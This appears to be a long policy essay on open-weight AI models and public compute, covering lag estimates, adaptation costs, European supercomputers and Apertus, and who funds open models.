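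0.40² + 60 × 0.01² = 0.166

If every download counts toward the original model developer's share, Alibaba has the whole market and the index is 1. The lower figure better reflects how many people can adapt a model, while the higher figure better reflects how many can make the model that everyone else adapts.

Longpre and colleagues use both methods. Their charts of market share over time credit the original developer, but the annotators traced the ancestry of only the 2,875 popular models, so thousands of small adaptations probably still count as their uploaders' own work. The indices for countries and developers were between about 0.3 and 0.6 in 2021, then fell steeply, and rose again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen gained downloads. More people were adapting models, but they were starting to depend on fewer original developers.

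#### How much the adapters do

Much adaptation is repackaging. Three groups that convert and compress other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. Many more people can use a model that fits on a laptop than one that needs a server, but repackaging leaves the model's abilities largely unchanged.

Other people adapt a model by training it further. Among the popular models, about 21% of downloads were of models made by ordinary fine-tuning of an earlier one, 16% by continued pretraining and 4% by quantisation. The annotators counted a model as derived whenever it inherited existing weights, even if the same developer had made both. These percentages therefore include companies improving their own models and are an upper limit on how much outsiders had done at this stage.

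People who adapt downloaded models also know less about those models than they used to. In 2022 and earlier, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose training data was both documented and public. By 2025 that share had fallen to 39%, and open-weight models without such disclosure had overtaken fully open source ones for the first time.

The fall partly reflects a change in what people download. About three-quarters of the early downloads were of models such as BERT, which sort or index text rather than write it, and whose developers mostly trained them on well-known public sources. People then turned to chatbots and image generators, whose developers disclose less. The measure also treats adapted models oddly, because the annotators judged them only on the data added during adaptation. A version of Llama fine-tuned on a public data set would count as disclosed, although Meta keeps Llama's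 original data secret. If the maker of an adapted BERT said nothing about the added data, that model would count as undisclosed.

#### Why downloads are a weak measure of building

The median download in 2025 was of a model with 406 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth the size of Kimi K3. The mean was 20.8 billion because a few people download enormous models. Shares of all downloads therefore mostly reflect people working with small, specialised tools, and are weak evidence of who can build advanced AI.

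Download logs also don't record what people do with a model after downloading it. Thirty students who each download a model for a class count thirty times as much as a cloud company that downloads it once and serves a million customers. Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 may appear in the logs as a handful of downloads, and Composer 2, which Cursor sells through its own product, would not appear at all. The logs probably overstate how many people build something and miss some of the most advanced work. Longpre and colleagues recommend using the logs for broad trends, not precise measurements of concentration.

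### How far behind the starting point is

Anyone who builds on a downloaded model starts from the current level of open-weight models. If that level is two years behind the best closed models, few customers will want what they build. Estimates of the lag since October 2025 range from about two to ten months, mostly because researchers measure different things.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026, it used a different method. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. On average, the open-weight models lagged by four months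 and scored eight points lower, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open-weight models may be no further behind than before, because the two estimates use different methods and four months is well within the range of the earlier one.

#### What counts as catching up

The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. In the May estimate, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples drawn to allow for noise in the scores. If the open-weight model's own score had to be higher, the same models and test results would give an average lag of six months, which is 50% longer.

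#### When the clock stops

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag on the day the weights come out, using a different index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed and it was still the best open-weight model.

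If a new leading open-weight model is L months behind when it comes out, and the next one comes n months later, the average lag over that period is

L + n/2

If the lag is two months at release and releases are four months apart, it grows to six months before the next release and averages four. Figures measured on release day therefore slightly understate the lag for a developer choosing a model on a random day.

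#### Which tasks

The lag also depends on the kind of work. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. Mozilla calculated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete on their own.

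Two government institutes, CAISI and AISI, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. CAISI judged it about equal overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier, and about equal in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it performed more like Opus 4.5, which was seven months old. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, so the gap in hacking seemed to be narrowing. The longer lag on long tasks matters to builders because much of the demand is now for agents that can work for hours without help.

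#### Public and private tests

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones are longest on tests with private questions. A 2026 comparison on 17 benchmarks recorded when a closed model and an open-weight model first passed each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. The lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones.

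Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and a developer with fewer customers has more reason to aim for high test scores. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too low. But part of the difference has an innocent explanation. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can lower the score.

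For someone deciding whether to build on a model, eight to ten months is probably a more accurate estimate than three. Customers' problems are more like private tests, because the model's developer has never seen them.

#### Models that nobody outside can use

All these estimates count from when the closed company releases its model or gives outsiders enough access to test it. The company may have had the model for months by then. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that leading companies may have stronger models than the ones they release. A comparison of publicly available models would leave out Claude Mythos Preview, for instance.

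The lag between a closed company and an open developer is roughly the gap between their public releases, plus the time the closed company kept its model private, minus the time the open developer did the same. If Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro two months after Anthropic released a matching model, and Anthropic had used its model internally for three months before release and Moonshot for one, the lag would be four months. The periods of private use are guesses, but closed companies usually have more reason to delay release, because they spend longer on safety tests or want to keep an advantage.

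This matters most at level five. A closed company's researchers can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help develop its successor, while everyone else has to do that work with an older model.

### Building a new model on somebody else's

Starting from a good downloaded model saves a builder a great deal of money. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, the model under Cursor's Composer 2. At 30% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $11 million, excluding experiments. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token. If K2.5 does the same, training it on another trillion tokens takes 6 × 32 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.9 × 10²³ operations. This is about 3% of the original compute and costs roughly $360,000. Reinforcement learning is an additional expense, and for an agent it can easily cost more than the continued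 training.

Distillation can cost even less. DeepSeek made one of its smaller reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers from its own much larger R1. It used about 800,000 examples. If these averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, the training took about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or less than $3,000 of chip time. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 2,000 times as many, to train its own reasoning model of the same size. A builder can therefore transfer an ability from one model to another cheaply, but DeepSeek was not a new builder. It already knew how to pretrain, and it first had to make R1 and generate the answers.

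Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, is a better example of an outsider. In July 2023, within days of Meta's release of Llama 2, it published Stable Beluga 2, a fine-tuned version of the largest Llama 2 model. Epoch AI scores Stable Beluga 2 at 116.4 and Meta's own chat version at 113.1, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the improvement may not be real. The version of GPT-4 released four months earlier scored about 126. Stability AI therefore closed at most a quarter of the gap between Meta's chat version and GPT-4, and the quality of its model depended largely on the base model.

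Better post-training has since made larger improvements possible. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an Italian account of the release, reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. In two months, post-training took the model from about Claude Opus 4.6's level at hacking to building complete cyberattacks on its own.

An outsider who started from the same base could in principle have achieved a similar improvement without pretraining anything, but Z.ai also had the reinforcement-learning environments, the compute and a team that already knew the model well. Level three is therefore open to companies like Cursor, which have money, good engineers and plenty of data from their own customers. A university group or a small firm that downloads the weights would still need the environments, compute and expertise.

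### Training from scratch

At least seven organisations have pretrained an open-weight model close to the frontier, meaning that on release it roughly matched a closed model less than a year old. The lags given in days are Raschka's. For OpenAI and Alibaba, the lag is measured from the closed model with the nearest score in Epoch AI's data, and for Z.ai it comes from CAISI's tests. Because these measures differ, the table can't be used to rank the seven.

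| Organisation | Country | Model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | US | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3-235B, July version | July 2025 | About 3 months |
| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | About 6 months |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months |
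| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Amazon | US | Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

The count assumes that Amazon pretrained Ergo itself. Two others might belong on the list. In October 2025, Epoch AI thought MiniMax's M2 was probably better than DeepSeek-R1, but had too few test results to give it a score. The largest K2 Horizon model is a weaker candidate because of its poor results in science. A stricter definition of "close" would shorten the list again. Only Moonshot's latest model is now within about three months of the best closed one.

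Four of the seven (Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Amazon) were already among the largest technology or AI companies in the world. The other three, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, joined the leading group with much less money. Downloaded weights may have helped them in small ways, because a team can use another developer's model to filter its data, write practice questions or run cheap experiments. There is little evidence on how much this helped, but their own experiments and other companies' published methods seem to have been more important.

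The cost of a single run explains only part of why the list is so short. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about nine times as many as the main Olmo 3 run. On the assumptions used above, that run would cost around $18 million, which thousands of companies could afford. But if final runs made up 12.3% of DeepSeek's research compute, as Denain and Wu estimate for Z.ai, the whole programme would cost about $150 million. A company would also need people who know which experiments to run.

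Below the frontier, more groups can pretrain, including Ai2 and Marin. Marin built its first large model with published methods and data and Google's chips, rather than anyone's weights, which is fairly good evidence of what helps new builders start at this level. Downloading Llama would have given the group a model of about the same quality immediately, but would have taught it much less about making one.

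At level five, the evidence is mixed. According to Epoch AI, Llama 3.1 405B was about as capable as the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, so an open-weight developer can reach the frontier. But Meta used an enormous amount of its own compute to get there, and keeping the weights private would not have reduced its ability to build. Epoch AI also found that American developers had made every frontier model since 2023, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Years of downloadable models had brought other developers closer to the frontier, but none had taken the lead.

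### Data that would settle the dispute

Hugging Face could answer part of the question from its existing records. It could publish the share of downloaders who, within a year, upload a version of the model they have trained further, and how many of those versions get at least 200 downloads from other people. If one downloader in 50 uploaded such a version, open weights would be creating builders on a large scale, whereas a share of one in 100,000 would mean that nearly all downloaders were users.

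These records would still miss companies that keep their adapted models private. Developers could help by stating, for every derived model or product, which model they started from and how many GPU-hours they added. The GPU-hours would distinguish a weekend of fine-tuning from a project like Composer 2. Few companies will volunteer this information, but a government could make it a condition of free compute.

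The most useful study would follow organisations over several years. Researchers could find every organisation that put at least 10,000 GPU-hours into somebody else's model in 2025, and check in 2028 how many had pretrained their own. They would need to compare these organisations with others of similar size that had used only closed models. Even a large difference would not prove that open weights had caused it, because ambitious companies are more likely to choose open weights.

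The $20 million revenue threshold in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 offers a rough way round that problem. Companies that sell access to models are probably similar in ambition and skill whether their revenue is $15 million or $25 million, but only the smaller ones can use K3 without a separate agreement. If the smaller companies offered many more adapted versions of K3 than the larger ones, the most likely reason would be their free access to the weights.

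## Whether public compute is large enough and reaches new builders

Marin could train its models from scratch because Google supplied the chips. Governments hope public compute will give the same chance to groups without such a sponsor. It can't if the machines are too small to train a useful model, or if most of the computing time goes to people who could already build one.

### Public machines and private fleets

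JUPITER, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Alps, the Swiss national machine in Lugano, has 10,752. A GH200 has the same rated speed for AI training as an H100, so these counts are also H100-equivalents. *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), a study by the European technology think tank Interface, compares the two machines with xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 AI chips.

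The gap has opened quickly. The table compares today's public machines with Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's fleet in earlier years.

| End of year | OpenAI's fleet (H100-equivalents) | JUPITER as a share | Alps as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 23% | 10% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.4% | 0.6% |

Even with its other public machines included, Europe has far less public compute than OpenAI has. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *AI Factories Update* lists 30,324 GPUs in its working systems and another 27,104 on the way, most of them for JUPITER. Together they would equal 3.3% of OpenAI's fleet if every one were as fast as an H100, but many are older and slower.

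In August 2026 EuroHPC ordered LUMI-AI, a supercomputer with AMD chips that the French state-owned company Bull will build in Finland. It will cost €388 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). Anthropic spends about the same amount on compute every four days at its third-quarter rate.

### When the gigafactories open

The planned gigafactories are much larger. Interface's *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026) cites a report from May that the European Commission was considering four sites with about 75,000 chips each and three with about 100,000 each, for a total of 600,000. The tender requires only 40,000 at a large site, so the real total could be much lower.

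The first sites may not open until late 2028. If each chip does the work of five H100s, which is a guess, all seven sites together would hold 3 million H100-equivalents. That is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but OpenAI's compute will have grown by the time the sites open.

The public will also get only part of the computing time at these sites. The EU and national governments have firm plans to spend about €2 billion and might spend €10 billion in all. If an hour on one H100-equivalent costs €1 by then, half the price assumed earlier for these sites, €2 billion would pay for about 46,000 H100-equivalents running non-stop for five years, or roughly two JUPITERs. The full €10 billion would pay for about 228,000.

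| OpenAI's growth per year from the end of 2025 | Its fleet at the end of 2028 | All seven gigafactories, as a share | Time bought with the full €10 billion, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 14 million | 22% | 1.6% |
| 2.5-fold | 27 million | 11% | 0.8% |
| 4-fold | 112 million | 2.7% | 0.2% |

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, but it can hardly keep growing that fast, because at that rate it would, by the end of 2028, be more than five times that of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Growth of 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for world chip sales, is a safer guess. Even if OpenAI's computing power only doubles each year, the gigafactory computing power available to Europe's public users will be less than 2% of OpenAI's.

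This pretty much rules out level five, advancing the frontier. A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would occupy the whole of JUPITER for about four years. But training a model from scratch takes far less compute, and a Swiss team has already done it on a public machine.

### How many grants it takes to train Apertus

Apertus is a fully open language model from ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, and CSCS, the national supercomputing centre that runs the Alps supercomputer. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger model took roughly three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours to train, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026).

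The EU's Fast Lane grants stop at 50,000 GPU-hours, so a similar run would take

6,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 120 grants

Even 120 grants might not be enough in practice, because the chips have to work together. One grant can keep about 23 chips running for its maximum of three months. The Apertus team used up to 4,096 at once, which would exhaust a grant in 12 hours.

OpenAI's fleet is about 160 times the size of Alps, but Alps was still big enough to give the Swiss model about as much training compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, a much stronger model. The Swiss model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5.

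#### Sharing a scientific machine

CSCS had not designed Alps for jobs like this, and much of the early work went into stopping crashes. One cause was a Linux kernel bug that developers had fixed in 2022, but the version CSCS had approved for Alps still contained it. Another problem slowed communication between chips once the job grew very large. Coles and colleagues traced it with the manufacturers' help, and the fix is now in the public release of the network software, so other centres can use it without tracing the problem again.

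Projects that share a machine can also disrupt each other. For about two weeks during work on the second version of Apertus, another project needed all of Alps, so the Apertus team could train only at night and at weekends. While collecting images from the web, the Apertus team sent repeated requests to suspicious addresses, which led internet providers to block an address that the whole centre shared.

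*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that CSCS allocated 9 million GPU-hours to the project for that version. The main training runs used about 2 million, and the rest was for all other work, including post-training and experiments. The main runs' share was similar for Olmo 3. A government that budgets only for the final run will therefore leave its researchers far short of the compute they need.

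### How good Apertus is

The first release included the weights, checkpoints saved during training, and the code for training and data preparation. The team used only openly available data and excluded websites that had opted out of AI training, even from copies made before they opted out. For version 1.5, released on July 24, 2026, the team trained the same models further and added support for images, audio and much longer inputs, along with an optional reasoning mode.

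The table compares the larger model with others, using Xu and colleagues' scores with reasoning switched off. Olmo 3.1 is also fully open, while Llama and Qwen are open-weight.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
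| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 89.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 96.2 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 74.3 |

Apertus improved a lot in a year, but it still trails Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024. Swiss caution about data explains some of the gap. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which builds on Apertus, told Swissinfo that a truly open developer has to leave out some data, which makes the model worse (*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

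Olmo 3.1 is also fully open, and it is well ahead of Apertus 70B in mathematics and programming, even though its main pretraining run used about a sixth as much compute. The gap is even wider with reasoning switched on, where Olmo 3.1 scores 78.8% on a 2025 mathematics competition and Apertus 1.5 70B scores 21.7%. Ai2, which developed Olmo, had better training methods, particularly for post-training, and more experience, and a shortage of chips can't explain the difference in results.

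Apertus does best in languages that companies neglect. In one test, bilingual readers rated translations from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had produced them. For German into Sursilvan, a form of Romansh, the small Apertus 1.5 scored 77.1. EuroLLM, a European model almost three times its size, scored 3.5, and Ministral 3, from the French company Mistral, scored 0. The readers came from the developers' own circle, but it is hard to explain a difference that large by bias. No company would earn much from a model that writes good Sursilvan, so public money ought to produce results like this.

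### Who uses Apertus

People downloaded Apertus more than 4 million times within a year. Oleg Lavrovsky, who runs its user community, also told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. He is not a neutral source, and 70 deployments is few compared with 4 million downloads, but he can't see every private use.

Some uses of Apertus are substantial. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with it on the canton's own systems, and the Basel news site Bajour uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Researchers at EPFL used it as one of the bases for MeditronFO, a set of fully open medical models, according to ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026). AI Singapore adapted it for Southeast Asian languages in its SEA-LION project, and says it chose Apertus partly because it could find out exactly what was in the training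 data.

Other potential users have held back. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a tool that answers citizens' questions about the city. Liip found version 1.5 clearly better than the first version but still worse than commercial models at sticking to its sources. It has not used either version for clients. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that works extensively with Apertus, thinks the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

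Building Apertus has also trained people. The report on version 1.5 credits more than 100 people, mostly at Swiss universities and CSCS. Many of them now know how to prepare trillions of tokens of data or keep a training run going on 2,000 chips, which they could not have learned by downloading Llama.

Other teams have trained models from scratch on European public machines. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, used LUMI and JUPITER to train TildeOpen, a model with more than 30 billion parameters. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European research groups and companies, released the 9-billion-parameter Prelude on December 2, 2026. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that the release includes the weights, checkpoints, training logs and data for the main training phase, while the data for the last phase is still to come. According to OpenEuroLLM's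 *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, the group is also working on a 32-billion-parameter model.

### EUROPA

EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, won the EU's most ambitious award so far in a competition to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the model should perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities".

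The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. If that means 2.5% of all 57,428 GPUs, including those still on the way, EUROPA gets the equivalent of 1,436 chips running all year, or 12.6 million GPU-hours, about twice what training Apertus 70B took. If every chip were as fast as an H100 and ran at 30% utilisation, the award would provide 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is slightly more than DeepSeek V4-Pro took, so it would be enough for one training run on the scale of a leading Chinese open-weight model.

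EUROPA won't have enough compute for much else. GPT-6 Astra took about 70 times as much. Experiments took 82% of the compute for the Olmo 3 family, so EUROPA will have to do most of its experiments on other machines or rely on what its members and other developers have already learned. Domyn has another source of compute, a supercomputer that it built with Nvidia in southern Italy. It raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90% of it debt, to expand the machine, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*.

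The EUROPA model should come out in 2027 with about 500 billion parameters, according to *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports from October 30. Two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation have joined the consortium. On October 20, Domyn released a much smaller model, Domyn Edge, trained on the EuroHPC machine Leonardo. It has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, which took only about 2% of the compute EUROPA might use, so it is weak evidence that the larger project is on course.

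Domyn was also an experienced builder, which already had models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters when it won. Choosing an experienced team makes sense for such a large award, because a failed run would waste the equivalent of 250 Fast Lane grants. But EUROPA will mostly help an existing builder build a bigger model, and any new builders will have to come from the people it trains or those who use its model.

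### Who runs the AI Factories

Interface's 2025 study examined the first thirteen AI Factories' machines, the organisations that run them and the regions around them. All but two have a university or research institute as a partner. Slightly more than half include a private company or an organisation that supports companies. Only three offer introductions to investors or other funders, and one offers money to test a product idea.

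Nine of the thirteen factories also cover at least five industries, and only HammerHAI in Stuttgart focuses entirely on its region's strengths, engineering and manufacturing. Interface concludes that the factories are well placed to help researchers and support medium-sized models, but won't do much on their own for commercial AI.

That seems plausible, but the study's evidence covers who runs the machines, not who uses them. A university can allocate half its computing time to start-ups, and a factory with five corporate partners can end up serving professors. Settling the question requires records of who was awarded time.

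### What Polish start-ups wanted

For a 2026 study, Interface interviewed likely users. It held ten interviews, averaging 45 minutes, with five Polish start-ups (three in healthcare, one in space and one in defence), four industry and research bodies, and Cyfronet, the Kraków centre behind an AI Factory called GAIA.

| What they raised | Interviewees, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Storing data in Europe, at least where an industry requires it | 10 |
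| The cost of computing | 7, including all five start-ups |
| Protecting their data and intellectual property | 6 |
| A shortage of usable data | 6 |
| Slow or bureaucratic access | 5 |
| Wanting a managed system instead of bare machines | 5 |
| Help from local staff | 5 |
| Moving easily to and from commercial clouds | 4 |
| Separation from other users that would pass an outside audit | 3 |

Four of the five start-ups wanted the machines mainly for training. None described large language models as its main work. They build specialised systems, for example for medical use, and had little interest in gigafactories. For companies like these, 50,000 free GPU-hours could be plenty, and comparing JUPITER with OpenAI's fleet is not useful to them.

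They had received nothing yet, because neither of Poland's two AI Factories was running. Cyfronet wants to give start-ups free computing time without taking a share in the company, which makes it an alternative to venture capital. It can already do this with the half of the capacity that belongs to EuroHPC. For the other half, Poland still had to decide how to apply the EU's state aid rules, which restrict subsidies to particular companies. Other countries may face the same problem.

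One start-up wanted a decision within two to four weeks. EuroHPC aims to decide faster, in two working days for the smallest grants, four for the Fast Lane and ten for the largest. If the factories meet these targets, bureaucracy should be less of a barrier than the interviewees feared. Intellectual property may be a harder problem. One company had already bought its own machines, partly to save money and partly because up to 95% of its value lay in data it had collected and labelled.

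Interface interviewed only five start-ups, and it chose them from industries with unusually strong reasons to want public compute. The companies could also say they would welcome free compute without committing to use it. The interviews are good evidence of what such companies need, but they can't show how many would apply. Interface says it has no evidence on whether demand will exceed supply.

### Counting projects

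The American programme has been running for longer. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), NAIRR's users came from every state and included 6,000 students and the teams behind more than 600 research projects. In a later announcement, the NSF put the number of projects at more than 800 and set up a permanent operations centre under the San Diego Supercomputer Center, so NAIRR should outlast its pilot phase.

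The geographical spread is encouraging, because one of NAIRR's aims is to reach institutions outside the usual centres. But each project's share of the resources is small. If the pilot's $110 million had all been computing time, divided equally among 800 projects, each would have received about $137,500. That would buy 69,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, or about a twentieth of what the Olmo 3 run cost. Some of the money went to software, training and staff, so the real average was probably lower. A share of that size would pay for a lot of fine-tuning, or a study the size of *LinMix*.

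NSF calls NAIRR a "proven national research infrastructure", but its figures measure participation. A student who attends one course and a group that trains a new model each add one to a total. Neither announcement gives the number of models users trained or the number of users who had never trained one before.

EuroHPC's totals have the same weakness. It had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects since December 2021, an average of about 62,000 each. A node is one computer in the system, and most nodes with GPUs have about four of them. But the total also includes nodes without GPUs, and it covers physics and climate projects as well as AI. EuroHPC's update doesn't divide the hours between universities, start-ups, large companies and public bodies, so it doesn't show whether the small firms that the EU wants to attract are getting a fair share.

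EuroHPC and NSF could answer much of this from their application forms. For each award, they could publish the type of user, the GPU-hours granted and used, and whether the team had trained a model before. An auditor could check a sample of awards to see what the users produced.

To find out whether an award made a difference, the auditor would also need to know what happened to rejected applicants. In competitive calls, applicants who score just above the cut-off should be about as capable as those who score just below it. If, two years later, 40% of the narrow winners had trained a model and only 10% of the narrow losers had, the free compute would be the most likely reason. If both figures were 40%, the programme would mostly be paying for work that people would have done anyway.

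### Whether public compute has to match the frontier

Many supporters of public compute think OpenAI is the wrong comparison. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says the project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" but about giving organisations something trustworthy to build on. Interface similarly argues that governments should ask whom public compute is for, instead of assuming that every AI company wants to build the next ChatGPT.

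They are right about most of the levels of capacity, each of which needs its own test.

| Level | What would count as success | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Using a model | Public bodies do sensitive work with a model they control | Ticino's translation service |
| 2. Adapting a model | First-time users finish a fine-tuned model and keep using it | More than 100 versions of Apertus, of unknown quality |
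| 3. Building on a model | Outsiders add substantial new abilities that other people use | SEA-LION and MeditronFO are the best candidates |
| 4. Training from scratch | Teams pretrain their first model, then make a better one | Apertus and Prelude 9B as first models |
| 5. Advancing the frontier | A public project makes a model or finds a method that leading companies want to copy | Nothing comparable; EUROPA is due in 2027 |

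At level four, a second model is a much better sign than a first, because a government can pay for one training run out of national pride and then lose interest, and the team will leave for companies. The Swiss plan to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027. Version 1.5 continued training from the first model's weights, so a new model trained from scratch would show whether the team can make better use of the same machine.

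It is still fair to judge projects against the frontier if they promise to reach it. The Commission said EUROPA would "match the best", so it can't use Schlag's argument to defend the model if it turns out to be two years behind. The size of the gap also matters to a country that wants public compute to end its dependence on American or Chinese companies, because its businesses will keep buying foreign models if the local one is much worse.

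Most governments can't pursue all five levels at once. At its peak, the reservation for Apertus 1.5 and related work took up about 22% of the GH200 chips in Alps, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about giving one project so much. The 9 million GPU-hours would have been enough for 180 full Fast Lane grants. Those grants might have helped 180 small teams adapt models or train specialised ones, but Switzerland would then not have a team that can train a 70-billion-parameter model.

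## Who pays for open models, and whether they will last

Governments have paid for a few open models, such as Apertus, but companies pay for nearly all of the strongest ones and can stop releasing weights at any time. If they stopped, existing copies would keep working, but anyone who adapts or builds on open models would fall further behind every month. Teams that train from scratch would lose much less.

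Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, doubts that good open-weight models will keep coming, as many people in the industry assume. He compares them to generic medicines, which keep the prices of branded drugs down, and worries that a handful of developers could charge far more if open models disappeared. His evidence was that licences were getting stricter, Meta had stopped releasing its best models, and Alibaba was offering some models first, or only, through its own service. Meta has since changed course again, and Alibaba released the weights of Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, in August 2026. Licences have become stricter still, with Kimi K3's including a revenue threshold.

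Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, says in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* that he is pessimistic about open models for the next five years, because the closed companies' advantages in compute, data and talent build on one another. He is optimistic about the period after that, because foreign governments and many companies won't want to depend on a model that the US government can switch off. But he admits that this demand alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will supply open models.

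### Why volunteers can't pay for training

Open-source software depends largely on donated labour. A programmer spends an evening fixing a bug in Linux, and everyone can use the fix for years. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that training a model also takes a lot of hardware and electricity, which somebody has to pay for. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind.

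If 10,000 volunteers each lent a home graphics card a tenth as fast as an H100 for eight hours a night, they would provide 8,000 H100-hours a night. At that rate, the 8.34 million GPU-hours used for the Olmo 3 family would take almost three years. Home internet connections are also far too slow. At 100 megabits a second, uploading the 64 gigabytes of corrections from one training step of a 32-billion-parameter model takes nearly an hour and a half. Researchers have found ways to exchange corrections less often, but the volunteers would still have too little computing power.

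Donors can give money instead, and a rich philanthropist could afford the $16.7 million that Olmo 3's chip time would cost. Nathan Lambert told Ball that Ai2's budgets were around $100 million and raising such a sum again would mostly mean befriending a billionaire. A single run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would cost about 17 times as much. An old bug fix also stays useful, while most builders want a new model within a year.

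### What the sponsors get

Economists call products that people use together, such as printers and ink, complements. A company that sells one gains when the other becomes cheap. Free models therefore help Nvidia sell chips. According to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026), Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz probably also see open models as a way to increase demand.

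Giving a model away makes sense for such a company if

m × S > C

where C is the cost of developing the model, S is the extra sales it brings, and m is the share of those sales that the company keeps as profit. If a chip maker keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar, a $1 billion model has to bring in about $1.7 billion of sales. That is plausible for Nvidia. A $100 billion model would have to bring in $167 billion, and Lambert thinks this strategy starts to break down as costs approach such sums.

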